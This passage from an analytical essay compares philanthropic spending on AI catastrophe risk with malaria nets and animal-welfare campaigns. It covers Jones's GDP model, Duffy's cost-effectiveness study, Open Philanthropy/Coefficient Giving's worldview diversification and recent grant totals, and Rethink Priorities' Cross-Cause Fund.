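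Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. Jones uses what he considers low values for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%) and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

That shortcut treats the effectiveness of spending as fixed, but it depends on how much society has already spent. In the full model, safety spending has diminishing returns and can remove only part of the risk. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations.

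| Extinction risk without safety spending | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |

(The last row is not in his paper but follows from his formula.)

Dividing the baseline risk by ten cuts the budget from almost a sixth of the economy to nothing, while multiplying it by ten raises the budget only two and a half times. The budget falls to zero because even the first dollar is worth spending only if it does more good than it would as ordinary consumption, which under Jones's other assumptions requires a risk above about 0.24%. When the risk is high, the budget grows slowly because people who already spend heavily on safety have less left to live on, so each further dollar is a bigger sacrifice, and it also reduces the risk by less.

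If spending a year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk, the best share to spend falls from 15.8% to 7.2%. If it eliminates 80%, the best share also falls, to 12.5%, because society needs less money to remove the risk. Halving the value of life to $5 million lowers the best share to 8.3%. Adding one future generation the size of the present one, with twice as much life ahead of each person, raises it to 29.5%.

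Jones admits that nobody knows these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the other main inputs varied too. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of simulations with a best share of zero fell to about 13%. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion is much safer than any particular percentage, because the effectiveness of the spending is a guess.

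### When a life costs $5,000

Both arguments concern what a government or a whole society should do with its own money. Money that a society doesn't spend on AI risk would go to ordinary consumption, or to regulations that save American lives at several million dollars each. A donor could instead use the money to save children's lives for about $5,000 each. A donor who counts everyone in the world has about 27 times as many lives to protect as the American government does, but can save each one for a 1,400th of the government's lowest figure. To be worth funding, AI work therefore has to reduce risk about 50 times as much per dollar for the donor as for the government, before any discounting.

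Shulman and Thornley's programme doesn't clear that bar. Reducing the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, which at $400 billion costs $80,000 per life. The 0.5-point reduction lowers the cost to $16,000 per life. The $10 billion for AI could still compete, but only if it removed about 4% of the decade's AI risk if Ord is right about the size of that risk, or about 40% if the risk is a tenth as large.

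AI safety spending looks even less cost-effective under Jones's baseline assumptions. One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion, so his assumptions imply that the first $100 million removes only about 0.0001% of the risk, roughly a ninetieth of what it removes in the worked example. Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, that would save about 9,200 lives at a cost of $11,000 each. A donor could therefore agree with Jones that the United States should spend a sixth of its economy on AI safety and still be right to buy nets. However, Jones chose his numbers for spending on the scale of an economy, and the first few hundred million dollars probably achieve much more than his curve implies.

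*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an early attempt at the donor's version of the calculation, also produced an unfavorable result for work on AI and similar risks. It assumes that extinction would take an average of 32.5 years of life from each of 7.6 billion people, that the risk is 1% over the century, and that spending $1 billion every year would reduce that risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. The average estimated cost was $9,200 per year of life, about 92 times Coefficient Giving's current standard of $100 per healthy year. If the risk were ten times higher, the cost would still be about nine times that standard.

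In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland estimated that work on existential risks in general costs $125 to $1,250 per life, which would make it much more cost-effective than bed nets. One commenter objected that these figures come from a proposed funding threshold, the price donors should be willing to pay for each basis point of risk reduction, and that nobody had shown that projects exist at that price. If donors can find such projects, the objection seems to me only partly right, but the figures can't establish that they can.

 

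Another commenter was more hopeful about the first billions spent. He guessed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities. The next percentage point might cost over $100 billion, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities.

### People alive now

The timing of a catastrophe also matters to a donor who counts only people alive today. As a third commenter on Lifland's post pointed out, those people will grow old and die over the coming century whatever AI does, so a later catastrophe would take fewer years of life from them. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80. The average person alive today would lose 40 years in a catastrophe tomorrow, but only about 11 years on average in one at a random time in the next hundred years.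 If the donor measures the worked example in years of life, this raises the break-even risk level from 3.7% to about 14%. A 10% risk over the next decade therefore matters much more to this donor than a 10% risk spread over the century.

People alive today might also gain a great deal from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts a person-affecting perspective and supposes that superintelligent AI could cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, compared with the 40 that the average person has left now. If p is the probability that launching the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or p is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, p would have to be below 33%.

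These numbers make little difference to the comparison with bed nets. People saved from an AI catastrophe might live for 1,400 years, but so might a child saved from malaria today. Longer lives increase both benefits by about the same proportion, so the break-even risk stays near the original 2.4%.

Counting only people alive now or soon makes a large difference to grants that work by slowing AI down. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.76% of everyone alive. If AI would otherwise have saved them, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points to make up for those deaths. That is a thirteenth of a 10% risk but three quarters of a 1% risk, so a donor with this outlook should support delays only if the risk is fairly high and the extra time does enough to reduce it. Bostrom also considers delaying AI while safety research progresses, and the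 best delay is usually no more than a few years.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, notes that under Bostrom's model an immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk of doom, and finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom is open about this restriction and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Still, his results complicate the person-affecting case for AI safety, because the person-affecting view supports making AI safer much more strongly than it supports delaying AI.

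Few donors hold the view in this strict form. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so nearly all the hens that benefit from a campaign against cages haven't hatched when the donor pays for it. Someone who excludes future people because they don't exist yet would have to exclude those hens too. Counting everyone who will live reasonably soon is more natural.

### The next few generations

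In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the deaths of today's grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren. She assumed that population and quality of life stay close to current levels. She called this the common-sense case for reducing existential risk because it doesn't require believing that humanity will settle space or put a lasting end to danger.

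Duffy then invented twelve projects, each costing $100 million. They differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely an effect is to be good, how much harm a failure does and how much risk a success removes. The ranges for the amount of risk removed draw on earlier estimates by researchers in the field. The final column gives years of healthy life saved.

| Project, with Duffy's verdict | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if it works | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
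|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, extremely plausible | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2, extremely plausible | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3, plausible | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4, plausible | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5, plausible | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6, possible | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7, possible | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8, possible | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
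| 9, possible | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10, implausible | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11, implausible | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12, implausible | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Malaria nets save about 19 healthy years per $1,000 in the same study. Only the first project saves fewer, and any project that removes more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion saves at least ten times as many. Duffy doesn't trust differences smaller than tenfold because many of her inputs are guesses. By that standard, the first three projects are about as good as nets, the next two are about ten times better, and the "possible" ones are up to 40 times better.

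So counting the next few generations is enough to make a respectable case for AI safety over global health. But Duffy assumed that every project does more good than harm on average and that returns never diminish. The first assumption clearly favours the risky projects.

### Hens and shrimp

The comparison with animal welfare gives a very different result. Duffy included campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms, and stunning shrimp before slaughter so they don't die slowly in ice.

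To compare these with human health, she multiplied the suffering each one prevents by a moral weight with two parts. One is the probability that the animal is sentient, about 90% for hens and 40% for shrimp. The other is its welfare range, which measures how good or bad its experiences can get relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities estimated average welfare ranges of 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp, if they are sentient. Duffy also tried much lower ranges for sceptical readers, from 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and from 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp.

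With the organisation's own ranges, cage-free campaigns save the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000. Only project 11, the least plausible of the twelve, is at least ten times as cost-effective. None of the nine projects that Duffy considers at least possible is more cost-effective than the campaigns. With the lower ranges, the campaigns save 73 years per $1,000, and projects 7 and 9 are more than ten times as cost-effective.

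Duffy worked directly in basis points, so her results don't show how the ranking depends on p. Showing that requires another assumption, about what share of the risk $1 billion removes. In most of her scenarios, each basis point removed per $1 billion is worth about 118 healthy years per $1,000. The table uses this figure to find the break-even risk level for two possible shares. The first, 0.1%, is the worked example's rate without diminishing returns, and the second, more optimistic share is ten times as large. The risk here is the total over the next 120 to 180 years.

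| Alternative to the AI grant | Healthy years per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match it | Break-even risk if $1 billion removes 0.1% of it | Break-even risk if $1 billion removes 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | 0.16 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight | 1,132 | 9.6 | 96% | 9.6% |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower weight | 73 | 0.62 | 6.2% | 0.62% |
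| Shrimp ammonia, higher weight | 1,471 | 12.5 | impossible | 12.5% |
| Shrimp ammonia, lower weight | 18.5 | 0.16 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Shrimp stunning, higher weight | 38 | 0.32 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Shrimp stunning, lower weight | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.04% | 0.004% |

Changing the moral weight given to a hen moves the break-even risk by a factor of about 15, and changing a shrimp's moves it by a factor of about 80. Both effects are larger than that of a tenfold disagreement about p. Suppose two donors agree that the AI risk is 10% and that $1 billion would remove 0.1% of it. They should still choose differently if one accepts the higher weight for hens and the other accepts the lower, and more research on AI risk won't resolve that disagreement.

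The higher weights depend on debatable assumptions, including that pleasure and pain are all that matter for welfare. Duffy also assumed that cage-free campaigns have become no more than about 20% to 60% less cost-effective in recent years, and the ammonia project doesn't exist yet. But a sceptic has to reduce the hen's weight a lot before AI grants are clearly more cost-effective, and the case for the campaigns, like the case for nets, doesn't depend on the far future.

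### Whether animals would lose from a catastrophe

Duffy left animals out when she valued preventing extinction. It would be strange for a donor who accepts the higher weights to do the same, since human extinction would also end factory farming. A commenter on Lifland's post asked whether counting animals might make an AI catastrophe a net gain. If animals' lives contain more pleasure than pain, and the catastrophe killed them too, counting them might instead make the loss ten times worse.

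One of Duffy's readers estimated that the suffering of the world's farmed animals is 4.64 times as great as the happiness of its humans. If he is right and the ratio never changes, preventing extinction preserves more suffering than happiness. A higher p would then make AI safety grants more harmful, because they would be more likely to preserve that suffering.

The same reader calculated that the meat eaten by people whose lives are saved reduces the value of GiveWell's top charities by only 8.72%. This figure is so much smaller than the other result partly because it reflects how much poultry people eat in the countries where those charities work, whereas extinction would also end meat-eating in rich countries. A donor who worries about animals therefore has a much stronger reason to doubt the value of preventing extinction than the value of nets.

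There are good reasons not to act on the 4.64. If it shrank as much as the estimated value of cage-free campaigns does under Duffy's lower weight for hens, it would be about 0.3, and human happiness would easily outweigh the suffering of farm animals. The figure is also based on farming today, whereas her study covers more than a century, in which people might abolish factory farms or build many more of them. Wild animals could outweigh both humans and farm animals, and the reader who produced the estimate considers their welfare hugely uncertain. Many estimates of p also include futures in which AI takes control without killing everyone, and farming might continue in those futures.

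The dispute matters less to a budget than it might seem to. For donors who give hens enough weight to doubt that extinction would be bad, cage-free campaigns are already a better use of money than any AI project Duffy considers possible. Donors who give hens much less weight have little reason for that doubt.

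## Separate budgets for separate worldviews: Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, never settled how much hens and future people matter. Its staff found several answers plausible, and those answers favored different causes. A donor with a single answer could rank AI safety, cage-free campaigns and malaria nets, and fund the top one. In 2016, Karnofsky instead chose to put significant money behind each plausible answer, a policy he called worldview diversification.

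### Reasons to spread the money

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If this makes each hen's life 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Malaria nets at the time prevented the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should therefore think the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective as nets. Someone who values the human year 100 times as much should still think they are 100 times as cost-effective, and someone who thinks hens don't suffer in any way that matters should give the campaigns nothing. The two causes are similarly cost-effective only if a hen's year is worth about 1/10,000 of a human's, which would be a coincidence. One of them is therefore probably far better than the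 other, and a funder that cares only about expected good has a reason to spend its whole budget on the one it thinks is better.

His main answer is diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a fixed sum does five units of good if spent according to the best one and one unit if spent according to any other. He guesses that ten times the money does about twice the good, so a funder with ten such sums would do 10 units of good by putting them all behind the best worldview and 14 by spreading them evenly. If that ratio holds at every scale, the ideal split gives the best worldview 53% of the money and does nearly 16 units of good.

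This only works if the worldviews are fairly close. If the best one were nine times as good as each of the others, giving it the whole budget would do as much good as splitting the budget evenly. If it were 1,000 times as good, its ideal share would be 99.95%. Karnofsky conceded that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable once he allowed for how little he trusted the calculations. His distrust would have to be very strong to justify that conclusion, because his own hen figures imply gaps of 100 or 1,000 times and longtermist figures imply much larger ones.

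He also made an argument from fairness that doesn't require the worldviews to be close, or even comparable. If ten people with different values had to agree how to use a fortune before knowing which of them would get it, they might agree that the recipient would give a tenth to each person's favourite cause. On Karnofsky's ratio, the recipient's own cause would then get half as much good as it would from the whole fortune, while the other nine causes would get a great deal instead of almost nothing. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split the winnings.

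There are also more practical reasons to fund several causes. A funder with staff in each can expand one quickly if it changes its mind, and it can advise donors whose values differ from its own. It also learns more about its own judgement. If a cause has a 10% chance of producing a big success, a funder that backs only that cause will probably see no success and won't know whether it chose badly or was unlucky. With ten such independent causes, the chance of at least one success is 65%.

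Karnofsky thought the policy made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because gifts of that size don't run into diminishing returns. He also didn't recommend it to someone who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest. The direct comparison therefore still applies to most individual donors, and p matters a great deal in it.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for setting budgets. It gave to each cause until returns seemed to fall steeply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff compared grants with cash transfers to poor people where they could, and otherwise asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen its field. Open Philanthropy had enough money to make every grant that met these loose tests, so the causes hardly competed for money.

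### The 2018 figures

In 2018 Open Philanthropy tried to be more systematic because it expected to give much more in future. It divided the plausible views into three, one long-termist and two near-termist. A long-termist judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. A near-termist either considers only about the next 50 years or caps the number of future people who count. One near-termist view counts only humans, and the other gives most farmed species at least 1% of a human's moral weight.

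A funder could instead average the views, weighted by their probabilities, but the result can depend on the unit. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to the view that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human, and a 90% chance to the view that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken's average weight is 0.1%, which is enough to direct much of the near-term money to chickens. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then also astronomical, so chickens get no money. Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

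Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has explained the policy less formally. He says the reasoning behind several causes is compelling on its own terms, and in each case would justify giving that cause the whole budget. For example, one person thinks a day of suffering in a cage is about as bad for a chicken as for a human, while another wouldn't trade any human experience for any number of chicken-days. Weighting views like these by their probability tends to produce a budget that spends either everything or nothing on chickens, and small changes in the inputs can flip it. Berger would rather put some money into each cause. A rigorous justification for this has been hard to find, but it's a reasonable way to treat numbers that are mostly guesses.

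The 2018 update set out these expectations for the following years:

| Budget | Expected allocation |
|---|---|
| Long-termist causes | at least 50% of all available capital |
| Straightforward charity | about 10% of all available capital |
| Policy work | at least $50 million a year |
| Scientific research | at least $50 million a year |
| Farm animal welfare | no cut, with any growth left open |

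To set these numbers, staff were to start from how plausible they found each worldview and then adjust for how much was at stake under it. In one of the update's examples, a funder is 80% confident in one worldview and 20% confident in another, and grants based on the second would be 1,000 times as good if that worldview is right. The second should get more than 20% of the budget, but not the near-total share that a single calculation across both worldviews would give it. Staff would write down their preferred splits and discuss the differences, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

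Several of the figures were set for reasons outside the three worldviews. The money for policy and science was meant to attract good advisers and build expertise that every cause could use. The 10% for straightforward charity, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations, came from a moral intuition that the organisation's board shared. Some board members worried that without a serious commitment to plainly helping poor people, a funder with such ambitious causes could more easily deceive itself. A share under 1% seemed clearly too small, and one over 50% too large. The 10% was also a minimum, so Open Philanthropy would add money only if its other budgets gave less than that to straightforward charity.

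### Where the risk level enters

In the formula for a single grant, a tenfold rise in p makes an AI grant ten times as valuable, but nothing in the 2018 scheme makes the AI budget ten times as large. The long-termist share depends mainly on whether it matters that future people come to exist, and on how much to trust speculation about the distant future. Open Philanthropy thought there was easily over a 10% chance that a civilisation which survived the next few centuries could become enormous, very good and much safer than today's. Neither this figure nor Open Philanthropy's moral uncertainty is an estimate of AI risk. But p still matters indirectly, because someone who thinks catastrophes are very unlikely has less reason to believe that a grant made today can do much for the long run.

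One of the deals that Open Philanthropy imagined between people with different worldviews does depend on a risk estimate. Long-termist budgets get more than their original share if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years seems to be above X%, and near-termist budgets do if it seems to be below Y%. The update gave no values for X and Y. Suppose the deal moves $100 million a year to long-termist causes once the risk passes 5%. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% would then move $100 million a year, but raising it from 10% to 50% would move nothing more. The estimate also has to cover every cause of collapse, so the risk from AI is only part of it.

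Open Philanthropy suggested honouring this deal as if people had struck it before they knew anything about the actual risks. The long-termist budgets would then gain if the risks turned out larger than one might reasonably have expected. A 10% risk of civilisation collapsing would bring them no extra money if an uninformed person should have expected 10%, and it's hard to say what risk an uninformed person should expect.

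Within the longtermist budget, p affects spending more, because AI competes there with work on pandemics, nuclear war and peace between great powers. If the funder cut its estimate of AI risk tenfold, biosecurity might gain a lot of money, but malaria nets would gain none unless the cut also led to a deal between the budgets or changed someone's mind about longtermism.

A high p could matter in the near-termist budget too. In the worked example, an AI grant beats nets once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, counting only people now alive. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some work on global catastrophic risks might qualify on near-term, human-only grounds. If p is high enough and grants are effective enough, the long-termist and human-centric budgets could both end up funding AI safety for different reasons, so splitting money between those worldviews wouldn't diversify the funder's grants.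 Even then, the money for straightforward charity would stay out of AI, since the update reserved it for work that doesn't rely on speculative claims.

### What Coefficient Giving does now

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) lists dividing resources across multiple worldviews among the principles that stayed the same after the name change. The main practical change was that each programme became a fund that outside donors can join. Coefficient Giving directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $200 million from such donors in 2025, roughly a fifth of everything it directed that year. Donors who join a fund choose its cause, so their money needn't follow anyone's split between worldviews.

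Spending on the two main catastrophic risks has grown very quickly, as Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* shows:

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). Most of its grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

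Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the urgency. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, possibly within a few years, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner than before. Coefficient Giving also expects a large increase in philanthropic money, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. The post doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

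Shorter timelines can justify a larger budget this year even if p stays the same. Suppose a donor still puts the total risk from AI at 10% but now expects the danger in five years rather than 20. Money the donor was saving for the 2040s has lost most of its use, so it makes sense to spend it now. Shorter timelines might also raise p, because they leave less time to prepare, but the case for spending sooner doesn't depend on that.

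In his March 2026 letter, Berger argues in much the same way and doesn't cite a probability of catastrophe either. He had long doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. His view shifted because AI kept improving quickly when he had half expected it to slow down, and because people with short timelines had predicted this better than he had. He warned that AI giving might still not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb money later. Less than a year later, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. It seems unlikely that anyone's estimate of p tripled in those months, so the supply of money, the number of fundable projects and the speed of the funder's decisions probably explain more of the change.

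AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. Both budgets roughly doubled. If the funder had simply decided that AI had become more dangerous relative to biological threats, one would expect the AI budget to have grown faster.

When Coefficient Giving assesses individual grants in global health, its staff try to convert different outcomes into common terms. It says formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less informative for goals such as reducing the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism, so for these its staff choose intermediate goals, compare grants qualitatively and rank them. So even within the AI budget, where p might seem most useful, there is little sign that a grant's score rises or falls in proportion to it.

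These figures don't closely match the 2018 shares. AI and biosecurity received $416 million in 2025, at most 42% of a total that exceeded $1 billion. The funder hasn't necessarily missed its own target, because the expected 50% referred to capital over many years and some long-termist grants may fall outside these two lines. In 2026, the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations is surprisingly large, at $1 billion, at a time when, according to GiveWell, aid cuts have made needs greater. If the AI forecast holds, AI, biosecurity and GiveWell's recommendations will together receive about $2.15 billion, with about 47% going to GiveWell's recommendations, far above the 10% floor for straightforward charity.

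A growing total budget has allowed funding for both AI and malaria to rise steeply. Room for growth looked more limited in 2025, when *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described Good Ventures as approaching the level of spending that fit its founders' plans to give away their wealth. By March 2026, Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Berger still reports some zero-sum decisions between worldviews, but while nearly every fund is growing, Coefficient Giving can mostly avoid deciding how much malaria funding it would give up in response to a higher estimated risk of AI catastrophe.

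The health side of the budget also includes AI work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for proposals in which Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on how advances in AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. Those grants compete with other ways of improving people's lives, and a donor who put the risk of extinction at zero could still think them worthwhile.

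### Other large funders

Some funders specialise instead of dividing their money between worldviews. The Survival and Flourishing Fund often relies on expert panels and on regranting, in which other people distribute part of its money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside observer's analysis, used the websites of the 89 organisations that the fund recommended that year to assign each to one or two causes. About 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, a ratio of 12 to 1, which is more than twice Coefficient Giving's in the same year. The fund's advisers may put a higher probability on an AI catastrophe, or they may have seen better AI proposals. Sorting organisations by their websites is also a rough method.

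The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* shows other sources growing too. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Coefficient Giving can adjust its budgets to what these funders do, since a cause that others fund well needs additional money less. A tenfold rise in p across the field could therefore leave Coefficient Giving's AI budget unchanged if enough other donors responded first by giving more.

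### Whether the worldviews were drawn to fit the grants

A funder that could invent a worldview to justify anything it already funded would learn nothing from worldview diversification. The human-centric, near-termist worldview is the most open to the suspicion that it was invented this way. It requires setting aside the far future and also giving animals no weight, and critics doubt that many thoughtful people are seriously torn about both. Someone who sets aside the far future but gives animals even a little weight may end up funding work on hens or shrimp instead of malaria.

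Open Philanthropy's own account partly supports the critics. The organization admitted that some of its policy and science grants would not be strictly optimal under any of its worldviews, and that it made them partly out of inertia and because specialist staff preferred them. It also had no satisfying explanation of why straightforward charity deserved its own budget. These admissions suggest that Open Philanthropy shaped the framework to fit its grants at least as much as it used the framework to choose them.

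The funder's definition of the human-centric view was better than its critics sometimes allow. It covers both people who think species matters in itself and people who distrust any explicit estimate of a chicken's moral weight and, lacking a good one, fall back on convention. Someone who distrusts such estimates would presumably distrust longtermist ones too, but separate budgets exist so that no single person has to believe in all the worldviews behind them.

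One suggested fix is to sort causes by the kind of bet they involve. Global health would belong to a budget for reliable improvements in what people can do, AI safety to a budget for long shots with very high expected value, and animal welfare to a budget for reducing suffering. The choice between health and AI would then depend on how far to trust speculative estimates, about which reasonable people plainly disagree. The size of the AI budget might also depend more on how well anyone knows p than on whether p is 1% or 10%.

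The repair may not support the grants it was meant to support. A funder that valued health mainly for building human capacity might spend less in the very poorest places and more on education, or even on raising birth rates. Many people who pay for malaria nets do so because the nets save children's lives, and they wouldn't stop if those children added little to economic growth. That seems a good enough reason to have a budget for human lives, though it doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

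### Whether animals should get most of the near-term money

In Laura Duffy's study, cage-free campaigns are about 59 times as cost-effective as malaria nets with Rethink Priorities' weights for hens, and about four times as cost-effective even with the sceptical weights. So it's hard to see why one funder should give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations when the whole world spends less than $100 million on fighting factory farming, according to a dated figure from 80,000 Hours. In 2018, Open Philanthropy itself thought that a single calculation for near-term giving would probably put effectively everything into animal welfare.

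Diminishing returns are only part of the answer. On Karnofsky's ratio, each extra dollar in a tenfold expansion does a ninth as much good as the earlier ones did. If campaigns start out 59 times as good as nets, the extra money would still do more than six times as much good as nets. With the sceptical weights, it would do less than half as much. Someone who accepts Rethink Priorities' weights should therefore want a much larger animal budget despite diminishing returns, at least until the field has grown roughly tenfold.

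Open Philanthropy's best reply is a hypothetical case in which cage-free reforms are 2,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant, and nobody else will pay for it. A funder that used one metric would turn it down, because the money would do more than twice as much good for hens. Most people would find that hard to accept, including many who care about hens. Open Philanthropy concluded that a funder unsure between worldviews should take an extraordinary opportunity under one of them when doing so means giving up only an ordinary amount of good under another.

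But this principle supports only the best human grants. Buying more malaria nets is an excellent but familiar use of money, and an example in which the human grant is 1,000 times better than nets doesn't help the case for choosing nets over hens. The principle supports keeping a human budget and spending its first dollars very well. It does much less to justify the present funding gap between the two causes, and the critics seem to be right about that gap unless the funder gives hens much lower weights than Rethink Priorities does.

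### Trades that fixed budgets prevent

Dividing money in advance can also leave both sides worse off by their own standards. Suppose the people in charge of the AI budget think that a dollar now does as much good as three dollars in 2031, because they expect the decisive period to come soon. The people in charge of the health budget think a dollar now is worth only $1.20 in 2031. If the health budget lends $100 million today in return for $200 million in 2031, each side gains by its own reckoning. Strict annual budgets would rule the loan out. (The health side should ask for good terms, since the AI side may be unable to repay in exactly those futures where it turns out to have been right about the danger.)

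Open Philanthropy knew about such gains and tried to capture them with its imagined deals. It named several formal rules for bargaining between worldviews but was unsure how to apply any of them. It also had practical reasons to keep budgets fairly stable. Programme staff plan better when they know what they will have next year, and someone who understands poultry farming can't easily judge an AI grant against a cage-free campaign. When budgets had to change, Open Philanthropy preferred to change them gradually over several years. This makes sense in most fields but is of little use to someone who expects transformative AI within that time.

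The budgets are less rigid in practice than in the 2018 scheme. Coefficient Giving tries to equalise the good done by the last dollar within causes and, in Berger's words, "sometimes across cause areas". Its sharp increases in 2026 were also faster than its old preference for gradual change would have allowed.

Under a deal that depends on the risk level, a high estimate of p would bring money to one side and a low estimate to the other. Nobody can observe p, so someone on the staff has to estimate it, and people on each side would have a reason to argue for the estimate that favors their side. The funder could instead tie the transfer to something visible, such as AI systems passing an agreed test of dangerous ability. That would be harder to dispute, but by the time a system passes the test, some of the grants that might have reduced the danger could be too late to help.

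## One model for all causes: Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities thinks donors should decide openly how many malaria nets a given cut in AI risk is worth, instead of keeping a separate budget for each cause. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a single model to divide them among causes. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of the effort effective altruists spent in 2025 on choosing where to give went into comparing options across causes.

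Rethink Priorities had released a similar tool in 2023, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which let users compare interventions in different causes. It was part of a research series on whether maximising expected value obliges a donor to put existential risk first. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post pointed out that the tool ran 150,000 simulations by default, but work on existential risk dominated only with billions. For example, if a grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, there is a 99.85% chance that 150,000 simulations will contain no success, so the grant will usually look worthless even if its true average value is enormous.

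### From effects to scores

The 2026 model compares eight existing funds instead of whole causes. Rethink Priorities (2026) chose GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund for global health, and the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund for animals. For catastrophic risks it chose Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and Longview's funds for nuclear weapons policy and frontier AI. The model then works as follows:

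1. For each fund, researchers run thousands to millions of simulations of what its grants achieve. The results stay in the fund's own units, such as years of human life saved or years of hen suffering averted.
2. They sort the effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and summarise the simulations under eight attitudes to risk.
3. Each worldview turns those summaries into one score per fund. It supplies a moral weight for each kind of benefit, a factor between 0 and 1 for each period and an attitude to risk. It also has a credence, which is how likely Rethink Priorities thinks it is to be right.
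4. The model hands out an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. Each time a fund receives money, its score falls, so another fund may be the better choice at the next step.
5. The model repeats the fourth step under several methods of settling disagreements between worldviews, then averages the resulting budgets.

The launch version had 14 worldviews and nine methods for combining them. Rethink Priorities also released the Donor Compass, a free tool that runs the model on a donor's own answers. Most users take a quiz with four main questions, but an advanced mode lets donors change all the worldview inputs.

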